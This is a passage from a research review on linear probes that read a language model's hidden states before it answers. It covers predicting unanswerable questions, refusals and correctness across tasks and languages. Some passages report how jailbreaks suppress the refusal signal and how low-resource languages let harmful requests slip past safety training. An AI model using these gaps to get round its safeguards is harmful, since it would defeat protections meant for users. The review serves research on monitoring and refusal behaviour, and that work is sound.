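| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

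Removing information from the states improved transfer in every model, perhaps because a large component for writing style had masked a component shared with mathematics. Dataset-specific cues can have the same effect on factual questions. Subtracting the style component weakens the probe on SelfAware but improves it on SUM.

The researchers then asked whether the two sets of known unknowns, SelfAware and KUQ, had more in common with each other than with mathematics. Their rule, fixed in advance, compared transfer between SelfAware and KUQ with wording removed against raw transfer to mathematics. All six models met it. However, removing the wording also raises transfer to mathematics, so the rule favored transfer between SelfAware and KUQ. With wording removed on both sides, only four models met it, and Qwen3.5-9B did so by 0.66 to 0.64. In Gemma 4 12B, the SelfAware probe scored 0.86 on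 the math sets, while the average transfer between SelfAware and KUQ was 0.72.

Residualization can remove too little or too much. It misses cues that word counts can't express, such as sentence structure, so some of the style may remain. It can also remove part of the real signal, because questions about the future tend to contain words like "will", and those words help make the questions unanswerable. Kamiński and colleagues say that settling the matter would take a set of known unknowns whose answerable questions match the unanswerable ones in wording.

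### Angles and layers

Kamiński and colleagues also found that, in the raw activation space, the direction for known unknowns lay further from the plane spanned by the math and passage directions than those two lay from each other. This gap was 5° to 16° and appeared in all six models. After whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, no model showed a reliable positive gap and three showed a reliable negative one. Using MuSiQue instead of SQuAD as the passage set also reversed the raw gap in both Gemma models.

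The choice of layer had a similar effect. Adding the last two datasets moved the common layer in three models, for example from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. Three of the six KUQ probes scored above 0.65 on SUM at the old layers, but only one did at the new layers. Under the rule, a score of 0.65 or less counts as poor transfer.

Kamiński and colleagues call the separation unresolved because it holds in every model under the raw measurements, but each control removes it in some models and no control on transfer removes it in all of them. If the representations were separate, the result shouldn't depend on whether the researcher reads layer 20 or layer 29. But transfer from SelfAware to SUM was still poor in three models after controlling for wording, so the results don't establish a single shared signal either.

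### Evidence from other kinds of question

The studies of passage questions also tested their probes on other kinds of unanswerable question. Lavi and colleagues applied directions derived from passage questions to SelfAware. F1 was 46% to 57% with the original cutoff and 71% to 79% after they reset the cutoff on SelfAware data. This is better evidence of a shared signal than transfer between SelfAware and KUQ, because a direction trained on passage questions cannot have learned SelfAware's writing style. It isn't conclusive, since the researchers didn't run a text-only baseline on the same transfer. Their prompt also encouraged the model to abstain, which may have made its states for different kinds of unanswerable question more similar.

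The same directions worked less well on CREPE, a collection of questions that rest on a false assumption, where F1 reached only 59% to 62% after the cutoff was reset. If Lavi and colleagues averaged F1 over the two classes, as they did for their passage datasets, always giving the same label would score at most 50%, so the directions transferred only slightly. Questions with a false premise may resemble answerable questions more than other unanswerable questions do, because the model has to detect the error before anything seems to be missing.

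Du and Hu tested their directions from impossible mathematics and code on other types of unanswerable question, and the results varied widely. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 on a set of unanswerable GSM8K problems and from 0.59 to 0.90 on FalseQA, another set of false-premise questions. Their main measure ignores a direction's sign, so a reversed ranking counts as a success and no score can fall below 0.5. If they also used it for these transfers, the scores near 0.6 are weaker than they appear, and a reversal like the 0.17 in Kamiński's matrix would not have shown up.

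In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 2's last-token activations for SQuAD and tested them on several constructed tasks. The probes did well on simple equations, where the unanswerable ones contained an undefined variable, though much better at layer 31 than at layer 20. They did badly on questions such as how old a person is, where the person was either the actor Gerard Butler or someone unfamiliar. Both versions of that question give the same information apart from the name, so whether the model can answer depends on what it has learned about the person. Missing knowledge in the model may therefore produce a different signal from missing information in the text, which would limit the use of probes trained on passages for trivia questions asked without one.

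The contrast between mathematics and facts also appears with a method that uses no labeled failures. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) measured how far a prompt's state lay from the average state of answerable prompts. This distance separated answerable from unanswerable mathematical questions with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84, but gave no reliable signal on factual questions.

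### When the information arrives over several turns

In a conversation, a question can start out unanswerable and become answerable later. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes such underspecified requests from ambiguous ones, which have several readings, all visible in the text. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but leaves out something needed to solve it. A model can fill in the missing value without saying so and carry that assumption through every later turn.

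Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark of 423 conversations about grade-school mathematics, small Python programs and writing sentences from data. The user reveals one fact per turn, in random order. In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out that she raises $108. Every turn counts as underspecified until the user has given all the necessary facts. In 21% of the conversations, the user has given them all before the last turn, so the turn number alone doesn't determine the label.

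The labels follow from a list of necessary facts for each conversation. Eight annotators, all co-authors, found that many lists included facts that merely confirmed a default. A second language model then shortened the lists, and the researchers dropped 81 of the original 504 conversations, leaving 1,661 labeled turns.

In the four smaller models, the researchers applied probes trained on single questions to the last prompt token at each turn of a conversation. At the middle and late layers, where the probes do best on single questions, the AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models. The best scores, 0.77 to 0.85, came from the first layer or two, where the hidden states mostly reflect surface features. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe's output switched to "answerable" an average of 1.3 to 2.3 turns too soon. A system that relied on the probe would stop asking questions while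 it still lacked information.

Some of the failure may come from the model's own earlier replies, which are in the prompt in a conversation but not in a single question. Leaving them out raised the best transferred score for the Granite model from 0.789 to 0.829, a small gain compared with the size of the failure. The direction that separates underspecified from answerable turns was also 57° to 81° away from all the single-question directions taken together, but these were raw angles, and whitening had overturned earlier conclusions based on raw angles.

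Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, with AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935. But a rule that used only how far along the conversation was scored 0.934, because facts accumulate with each turn. To control for this, the researchers compared only turns with the same number, such as all second turns. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81 over turns 2 to 4, and a TF-IDF classifier on the user's messages scored 0.79. So the states contain information about whether the user has said enough, but the probes recovered no more of it than the TF-IDF classifier did.

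### Using the probe to ask questions

The last experiment used conversation-trained probes to decide when a model should ask for more information. When a probe estimated at least a 50% probability that a turn was underspecified, the model was prompted to ask one clarifying question, and a simulated user replied with one fact not yet revealed. No probe was trained on the conversations it was applied to. The table gives the share of conversations that succeeded. The last column gives results for a prompt that restated everything the user had said so far, before the model answered.

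| Model | No intervention | Probe decides | True labels decide | Restating prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.764 | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.837 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.598 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.825 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.660 | 0.631 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.811 | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.856 |

Between 74% and 88% of the turns the probe flagged were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% of turns picked at random at the same rate. Intervening on the flagged turns reliably beat not intervening in only two models, and it made Qwen3.5-9B worse. Even intervening with perfect labels would have raised success by at most 0.08, and it also made Qwen3.5-9B worse.

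The muffin conversation shows why missed turns often did little harm. Qwen3.5-9B asked about the number of muffins per tray and then about the price. At the third turn, the user hadn't yet mentioned the donation, but the probe estimated only a 35% chance that information was missing, and the model answered $144. When the user mentioned the donation in the next turn, the model corrected its answer to $108. In every model, the success rates of conversations with and without a premature answer differed by at most 0.04.

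The larger obstacle was how the models used the replies. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result from a different approach, training models on multi-turn financial question answering. The models quickly got better at deciding when to ask, but they still struggled to combine the user's clarification with the rest of the conversation into a correct answer.

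## Is there a single signal that a model is about to refuse?

An answerability probe detects a reason to decline, but the model may answer anyway. A refusal probe is supposed to predict whether the model will decline. Models decline mainly because a request looks harmful or because they lack the answer, so a probe trained on one kind of refusal may miss the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this. Probes trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals.

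### Harm, refusal and missing knowledge

A probe that separates refused prompts from answered ones may be detecting that the request is harmful, that the model will decline, or that the model doesn't know the answer. The usual data for safety refusals doesn't separate harm from refusal, because it pairs harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. But harm and refusal don't always occur together. A model may answer a harmful request, or refuse a harmless one because of its wording, such as a question about how to kill the lights.

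Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mismatched cases to test two positions, both before the first output token. One is the last token of the user's request, and the other is the last token of the chat template that follows it. For Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they averaged the states of refused harmful prompts and of answered harmless prompts at each position. They then scored the state h of each mismatched prompt by which average it resembled more:

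s(h) = cos(h, μ for refused harmful) − cos(h, μ for answered harmless)

A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful prompts.

| Mismatched prompts | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

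A probe on the last token of the request would therefore mostly detect harm, while one on the last template token would mostly predict refusal. In Llama 2, the refusal pattern at the last template token appeared only in the later layers.

These results are averages over groups of prompts, so they don't show how often a single prompt's score would correctly predict the model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues expect the groups to overlap and say that zero may not be the best cutoff.

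The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals matters most when someone tries to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer harmful requests) weaken the refusal signal but leave most of the harmfulness signal in place. A harmfulness probe would then wrongly predict a refusal. It could still be useful for filtering prompts, and theirs detected unsafe ones about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that purpose.

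### Knowledge refusals and their opening words

Kazei trained probes on models' internal state at the end of the prompt to distinguish upcoming refusals from confabulations on ConfabQA, his set of questions about events before and after the models' training cutoff. The probes beat the strongest text baseline by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama margin is no larger than the variation between test splits. Llama refused 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, so there were few confabulations, and the date in a question is almost enough to predict a refusal.

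All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, while 156 of its wrong answers were on questions about earlier events. To check whether the probe was only detecting dates, Kazei repeated the test using only the questions about later events, which included 147 refusals and 246 wrong answers. The probe's lead over the text baseline grew to 9.6 points, so it was detecting more than the date.

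The probe relied mostly on information about the first word of the answer. Kazei passed the probe's direction through the step that turns Qwen's final state into scores for each vocabulary token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". He describes the signal as a commitment to that opening rather than a general representation of what the model knows.

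The probe would therefore probably work on new topics if the model kept refusing in the same words, but it would be less reliable on refusals that open differently. It may wrongly predict a refusal when an answer begins with "As of 2024". Kazei also analyzed Qwen's states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many separate features. The feature tied to the "as" opening was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of the wrong answers.

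A simpler predictor might do as well as the probe. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers about later events, all the refusals and three of the wrong answers opened with a word from the refusal vocabulary. A rule that predicted a refusal whenever the model's most likely first token was one of those words would have averaged 95% accuracy over the two classes, compared with 87.4% for the probe on the full set. The sample is small and the two figures come from different questions, but the comparison suggests that first-token probabilities should be a standard baseline for refusal probes.

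Kazei found no comparable feature for confabulation. Qwen seems to try to answer by default and to refuse only when something in the question triggers a refusal, apparently a date after its cutoff. Earlier work found that Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku do the reverse, refusing unless they recognize the subject. Kazei places Llama 3.2 3B in that group because it refuses so often. If he is right, the states before a refusal may reflect a trigger in one model and a lack of recognition in another.

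The Llama results are better evidence that a refusal signal exists outside questions about recent events. With equal numbers of refused and attempted questions, Llama's refusal probes beat the strongest text baseline by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA. But Kazei trained a separate probe on each dataset and never tested a refusal probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Llama refused enough questions in those two sets for such a test, while Gemma refused at most five and Qwen a few dozen, which is too few.

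### When abstentions count as errors

Many correctness probes count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so they partly predict refusals. "I don't know" answers scored at the low end of the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. A low score could therefore mean that the model would abstain or that it would guess wrongly, and a user would want to treat the two cases differently.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Sadeghi and Becker gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B and allowed the models to answer "I don't know". Each model answered every question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. The probe read the last prompt token and separated the questions a model never answered correctly from the rest. Abstentions made up 82%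 of the never-correct class for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma.

A short calculation shows what such a probe's AUROC can hide. AUROC averages over the positive cases, so if a share p of them are abstentions,

AUROC = p × (AUROC on abstentions) + (1 − p) × (AUROC on wrong answers)

Suppose a probe detects abstentions with an AUROC of 0.95 but wrong answers only at chance, 0.5. With the shares above, its overall AUROC would be 0.87 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma. It would look like a good predictor of failure even though it could detect only abstentions. Sadeghi and Becker didn't fit a direction to wrong answers alone, so their study can't show how much of the class-mean difference reflects abstention.

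They did compare uncertain errors, where the same wrong answer appeared in at most two of the five samples, with confident errors, where it appeared in at least four. Their probe flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones. But it separated the two no better than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A probe trained mostly on abstentions tends to miss confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

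A correctness signal can survive the removal of refusals. When Kazei dropped them, Llama kept about 83% of its margin over the text baselines. The comparison is slightly uneven because a language model labeled the answers for the test without refusals, while the original margin relied on text matching. However, the contrast between Llama and Qwen remained in a rerun with different labels.

Llama's states therefore carry information about both outcomes, but a single probe trained on the mixed label could rely on either. Its behavior on new data would then depend on how often the model abstains there. Labeling correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately avoids this problem and adds little work, since the same grading pass can assign all three labels.

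### New harm categories and harmless look-alikes

A useful predictor of safety refusals would have to work on kinds of harm that were missing from its training data. None of the studies here trains a probe on a model's actual refusals in some harm categories and tests it on others, so the evidence is indirect.

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were more similar across risk categories than harmfulness directions were. This favors transfer, because a probe on the last template token would need to detect only the shared decision to refuse. A harmfulness probe trained on one category would transfer less well to other categories.

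*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reads one refusal score from the model's state at the last prompt token and uses it to keep refusals stable when the model samples its answers very randomly. The paper also fits a second readout to the same state to classify harmful prompts into ten harm categories. This readout was trained on 10,583 prompts and tested on 982, with all ten categories in both sets. The test checks whether one state can carry both the refusal score and the type of harm, but not whether the refusal score works on a new type of harm.

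Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of refusals, using 11 groups of prompts. Ten groups contained prompts that a model should decline, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests for professional advice, requests that treat the model as a person, and questions too incomplete to answer. The other contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each group, they computed the class-mean difference between its prompts and harmless ones in Gemma 2 9B, at the template token just before the response. The 11 resulting directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

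Those cosines could arise without even a partly shared signal, because ten of the 11 directions used harmless prompts from the same source. If the average states of two unrelated groups and of the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to the other two are then 60° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. The shared comparison set could therefore produce about the typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 on its own.

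The pattern among the directions is more informative, because nearly all of them share the same comparison set. The safety and content-policy groups clustered together, apart from the groups where the model lacks an ability or the question lacks information. A probe trained on refusals of criminal requests is therefore more likely to work on hate speech requests than on incomplete questions. The groups are based on the datasets' labels of which prompts a model should decline, so the directions reflect the kind of request and only partly the model's behavior.

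Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can test whether a probe predicts refusal or only recognizes alarming words. Zhao and colleagues used such prompts from XSTest and found that, at the last template token, the model's representations of the refused ones were closer to those of refused harmful prompts. However, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the direction from answered harmless prompts to wrongly refused ones diverges from the direction for refusals of harmful prompts and changes from layer to layer. Wrong refusals also spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful prompts.

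Both findings can hold at once. For example, the answered harmless prompts could be centered at (0, 0), the refused harmful ones at (4, 0) and the wrongly refused ones at (2.5, 3). The wrongly refused prompts are then closer to the refused harmful ones (3.4 units) than to the answered ones (3.9 units). Yet the direction from the answered prompts to the wrongly refused ones is 50° away from the direction to the refused harmful ones. A probe trained only on harmful refusals would place the wrongly refused prompts on the correct side on average, but would separate them from the answered prompts less than a probe trained on wrong refusals could.

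### Why interventions don't show prediction

Most evidence for a single refusal direction, starting with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), comes from experiments in which changing a model's activations along that direction made the model refuse more or less often. These experiments show that the direction can influence refusal, but not that differences along it between ordinary prompts predict refusal.

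Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is greater than 1, where x and y are two coordinates of its state. Across ordinary prompts, x ranges from 0 to 2 and y is always 0. Raising y to 2 would make the model refuse nearly everything, so y has a causal effect on refusal. But a probe that read only y would have an AUROC of 0.5 on ordinary prompts, because y doesn't vary across them. All the information about which of these prompts the model refuses is in x.

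Real directions show a milder version of this gap. A direction that works well in an intervention can be a mediocre predictor, and the reverse. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, reading the state at the last token of a finished text, so these are not pre-generation results. The best directions for detection had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the class-mean difference, which refusal studies commonly use. For truthfulness, though, the best detection direction had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the models' behavior as the class-mean difference.

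Interventions also don't distinguish well between directions. Joad and colleagues found that directions from their 11 groups had nearly the same effect on refusal rates, even though the directions point different ways. To show that a direction predicts refusal, a researcher has to score new prompts without intervening on the model, then compare the scores with the model's responses.

### Refusal across languages

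Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and computed refusal directions from the tokens at the end of the prompts. In intervention tests, directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai each affected refusals in all the other languages. The directions were nearly parallel across languages.

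Parallel directions would help a frozen probe, because the weights learned in English would point the right way in German. But Wang and colleagues also found that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English. A probe with the right direction could still rank prompts badly, because the two groups overlap along it. Wang and colleagues interpret this weak separation as the reason harmful requests in other languages sometimes get past a model's safety training.

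Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with three languages that have much less training text. The table compares them with English and Yoruba. The silhouette score measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate into groups, where 1 means tight, distant groups and 0 means overlapping ones.

| Language | Harmful prompts the model answered | Silhouette score |
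|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The Belarusian direction carried over to the other languages about as well as the English one, except for a weak effect on Bashkir. The directions from Bashkir and Tajik didn't carry over reliably to any other language, and they had no clear effect even on the languages they came from. Ivanova concludes that universality holds only for languages in which the model already refuses harmful requests fairly reliably.

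The failure may have occurred because Qwen rarely refuses harmful prompts in Bashkir or Tajik. A difference between harmful and harmless prompts is a refusal direction only if the model refuses the harmful ones. Ivanova's method, taken from Wang and colleagues, keeps a harmful prompt only if the model's first output token is likely to begin a refusal. In these two languages, that step probably left few prompts, or unusual ones, from which to compute a direction.

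A probe trained in English could recognize every harmful request in Bashkir and still predict refusals badly, because the model answers 88% of those requests. To be useful there, it would have to detect the model's decision rather than the harm. The silhouette scores don't show whether it could, because they depend on distances in every direction, and a line can separate two groups that overlap in most directions. Scoring the probe on actual refusals in each language would test this directly.

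### Do knowledge and safety refusals share a direction?

Kazei left open whether the direction he found for knowledge refusals is the same as the one for safety refusals. Son and colleagues had already tested this on other models with 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set covers one topic and contains a request the model should refuse because it lacks the knowledge, one it should refuse for safety reasons, and an answerable version of each. For example, the target of a phone number request might be made up in one version and real but private in another. They kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

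The six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each further trained on both kinds of refusal. The probes read the last prompt token. The table covers only the three original models. It gives accuracies, where guessing would score 0.50, and the share of the native probe's margin over 0.50 that remains after transfer.

| Model | Native, knowledge | Safety → knowledge | Margin kept | Native, safety | Knowledge → safety | Margin kept |
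|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.947 | 0.847 | 78% | 0.818 | 0.589 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.962 | 0.805 | 66% | 0.816 | 0.580 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.962 | 0.859 | 78% | 0.856 | 0.586 | 24% |

The further-trained models gave similar results, keeping 75% to 80% of the margin from safety to knowledge and 26% to 39% from knowledge to safety. The gap appeared at every layer, and also in two newer models and in a matched set based on XSTest.

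Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend mostly on a shared refusal signal, while knowledge refusals depend more on a signal of their own. A related explanation is that probes trained on knowledge refusals may rely on made-up names as an easy cue. That would fit their high scores on their own data, and they would do badly on safety refusals, where the names are real. The poor transfer could also come from a badly placed threshold, which AUROCs for the same transfers would test.

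The successful transfer from safety to knowledge may also partly reflect the kind of knowledge questions in the set. Their topics include access to personal data, forged documents and misuse of computer systems. A request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist looks much like a request for private information, so a safety probe might flag it. Declining to name the winner of an award is quite different, so the result may not extend to trivia.

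Son and colleagues also found that the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along their common direction, but this follows from the cosine and isn't separate evidence. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c each have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) onto the line halfway between them. This is 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79, and it is 0.71 even for perpendicular directions.

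The two directions separated sharply only in the final layers. There, the shared component favored words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the directions distinguished words about availability from words about law and privacy. This suggests that a general refusal predictor should use the early or middle layers, where the two directions are most alike. But Kazei's probe for Qwen worked best at the last layer, where a probe is more likely to pick up the wording of one particular kind of refusal.

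*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) later found much less overlap. It used pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase, which was a real or fictional name for missing knowledge and a harmful or harmless action for safety. In Qwen3-4B, at the last prompt token, the cosine between the missing-knowledge and safety directions was 0.19. A third direction, for ambiguous questions, had a cosine of 0.16 with missing knowledge and 0.09 with safety.

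Several differences could explain the gap between 0.19 and the values above 0.70. Son and colleagues matched the topics of their knowledge and safety prompts and kept only prompts that the models refused. Itai and colleagues used trivia questions for knowledge and harmful instructions for safety, and the model didn't always decline the questions about fictional names, so their knowledge direction partly separates real names from invented ones. They also ran Qwen3-4B mainly in its reasoning mode, where the model writes out its reasoning after the last prompt token, and the decision to refuse may form only during that reasoning.

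A cosine of 0.19 is small but well above the roughly 0.02 expected between random directions in 2,560 dimensions. The corresponding angle of 79° doesn't rule out transfer, because two directions far apart can still rank prompts similarly if states that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Itai and colleagues demonstrated the overlap by intervention but did not train a probe on one kind of refusal and test it on the other. Llama 3.2 3B would suit such a test, because it refuses enough trivia questions to train a knowledge-refusal probe, which could then be scored on harmful requests and harmless look-alikes.

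## Why do predictors fail on a new task?

A probe that works on its own dataset may fail on a new one for any of four reasons. The model's internal states may carry no signal about the outcome on the new task. They may carry a signal, but along a different direction. The direction may still be right, but with scores shifted or stretched so that the old threshold no longer fits. Or the probe may have learned a cue that exists only in its training set. Most studies that try to separate these causes use post-answer probes, so they give only indirect evidence about pre-generation predictors.

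### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Native probe on the new task | Frozen probe's AUROC | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Near chance | Near chance | More labels and more flexible probes don't help |
| Different direction | Well above chance | Low | No single probe trained on both tasks does well on both |
| Shifted scores | Well above chance | Close to native | A new threshold restores accuracy |
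| Training-set cue | Well above chance | Low | Transfer improves when the training data break the link between cue and label |

If a probe trained on the new task itself (a native probe) beats chance, the model's activations do carry a signal for that task. Native probes on GSM8K beat chance by 15 to 17 points, so a missing signal does not explain why the trivia direction failed there. A native probe that scores at chance is weaker evidence that the signal is missing, because the layer may be wrong or the training set too small.

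A uniform shift or stretch of the scores can make a threshold useless, as seems to have happened with Ministral 8B on cities, but it doesn't change the ranking. Stretching some coordinates more than others can change the ranking too. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to two coordinates, each of which separates the classes by 1 with a noise of 1. Its AUROC is 0.84. If the noise in one coordinate triples on the new task, the AUROC falls to 0.67. A refitted probe, which would give the noisy coordinate less weight, reaches 0.77. The new task is therefore harder for any probe, but the old weights account for more than half of the drop in AUROC.

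A predictor can fail on a new task because that task uses a different direction or because the predictor learned a cue specific to its training set. In both cases, AUROC is good on the original task and poor on the new one. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the training data so that the cue no longer correlates with the label. Kamiński and colleagues did something close to this when they removed the part of each state that the question's words predict, and transfer from SelfAware to SUM improved in all six models.

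*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar check on post-answer states from Qwen2-7B. It uses 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and five wordings of each answer. A probe trained on the original wordings reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, so it hadn't just memorized the phrasing. However, the rewordings came from templates and every question came from one dataset, so the check gives little evidence about whether the probe depends on topic. The equivalent check for a pre-generation predictor would be to reword the question and see whether the predictor's score changes when the model's success doesn't.

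An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that the label's meaning has changed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A post-answer probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, so the probe had probably learned ordinary truth with the opposite sign.

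### How much an angle costs

Suppose that the averages of the two classes on the new task are d standard deviations apart, and that the states scatter equally in every direction. A probe at an angle θ to the line joining the averages picks up only part of the gap, d·cos θ. To find the AUROC, take one random case from each class and subtract their scores. The difference averages d·cos θ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the scatter of both cases contributes. The chance that it is positive is therefore

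AUROC = Φ(d·cos θ/√2)

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the general version, which divides the gap along the probe by the spread along it. This version requires the scores within each class to be bell-shaped.

| Cosine | Angle | AUROC, d = 1 | AUROC, d = 2 | AUROC, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
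| 0.2 | 78° | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With d = 2, a probe at a cosine of 0.5 keeps 62% of the native margin, and one at 0.2 keeps 26%. The same angle removes a larger share of the margin when the native signal is weak. At a cosine of 0.5, the probe keeps 53% of the margin for d = 1 and 85% for d = 4. Pre-generation correctness probes often have native AUROCs near 0.8, while post-answer probes on true and false statements can exceed 0.95. A rotation that leaves a post-answer probe useful could therefore leave a pre-generation predictor with little predictive power.

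### Seven tasks compared

The most direct evidence that the directions differ across tasks comes from *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025), which studies post-answer probes. The study ran Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA cover general facts, SQuAD asks about passages, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, and GSM8K contains harder ones. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

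For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the state at the stop token, which ends the answer, or at the token before it. They tried the last layer and a layer three quarters of the way through the network. Their main results come from the stop token at the last layer of Qwen, and they report similar results for the other combinations.

Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own subjects. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well to each other, had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most pairs were below 0.5. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how close a transferred probe's AUROC came to that of the probe trained on the target task.

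Azizian and colleagues conclude that the geometry causes the drop in performance, which a correlation can't establish. The correlation also leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Their p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ matches a test that treats the 42 ordered pairs of datasets as independent. They aren't, because each cosine appears twice and each probe contributes to 12 of the pairs.

They then trained sparse probes, which replace the penalty on squared weights with one on absolute weights, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, so a researcher can list the coordinates a probe uses. The sparse probes performed about as well as the ordinary ones. The probes for most pairs of datasets shared less than 15% of their coordinates, while those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%.

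Probes that use nearly disjoint coordinates may still use the same information. If two coordinates always hold the same number, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and chance differences in the training sample determine which. Two probes can therefore share no coordinates and have a cosine of 0, yet give every state the same score. Coordinates in real models are less redundant than this. Training sparse probes on two halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the task doesn't change.

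Azizian and colleagues also plotted the states with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep neighbors together. Most tasks formed their own clusters, while right and wrong answers were much less visibly separated. They take the clusters as further evidence that each task has its own geometry of truth.

The poor AUROCs within tasks are the evidence that more than an offset changes between tasks. If each task merely shifted its states, separate clusters would still appear, but a frozen probe's ranking within each task would stay the same. The clusters mainly explain why one threshold doesn't work for every task.

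### Mixtures of tasks

A probe trained on several tasks might not rely on cues specific to one of them, so Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. For every dataset left out, AUROC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on that dataset.

Next they asked whether the other tasks' directions contain the missing one. Given probes θ₁ to θ₆ from the six other datasets, they searched for the weights αᵢ that made the combined probe

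θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆

work best on the target, using the target's own labels. This combination also did worse than a native probe. They infer that the target's direction lies outside the space that the other six span.

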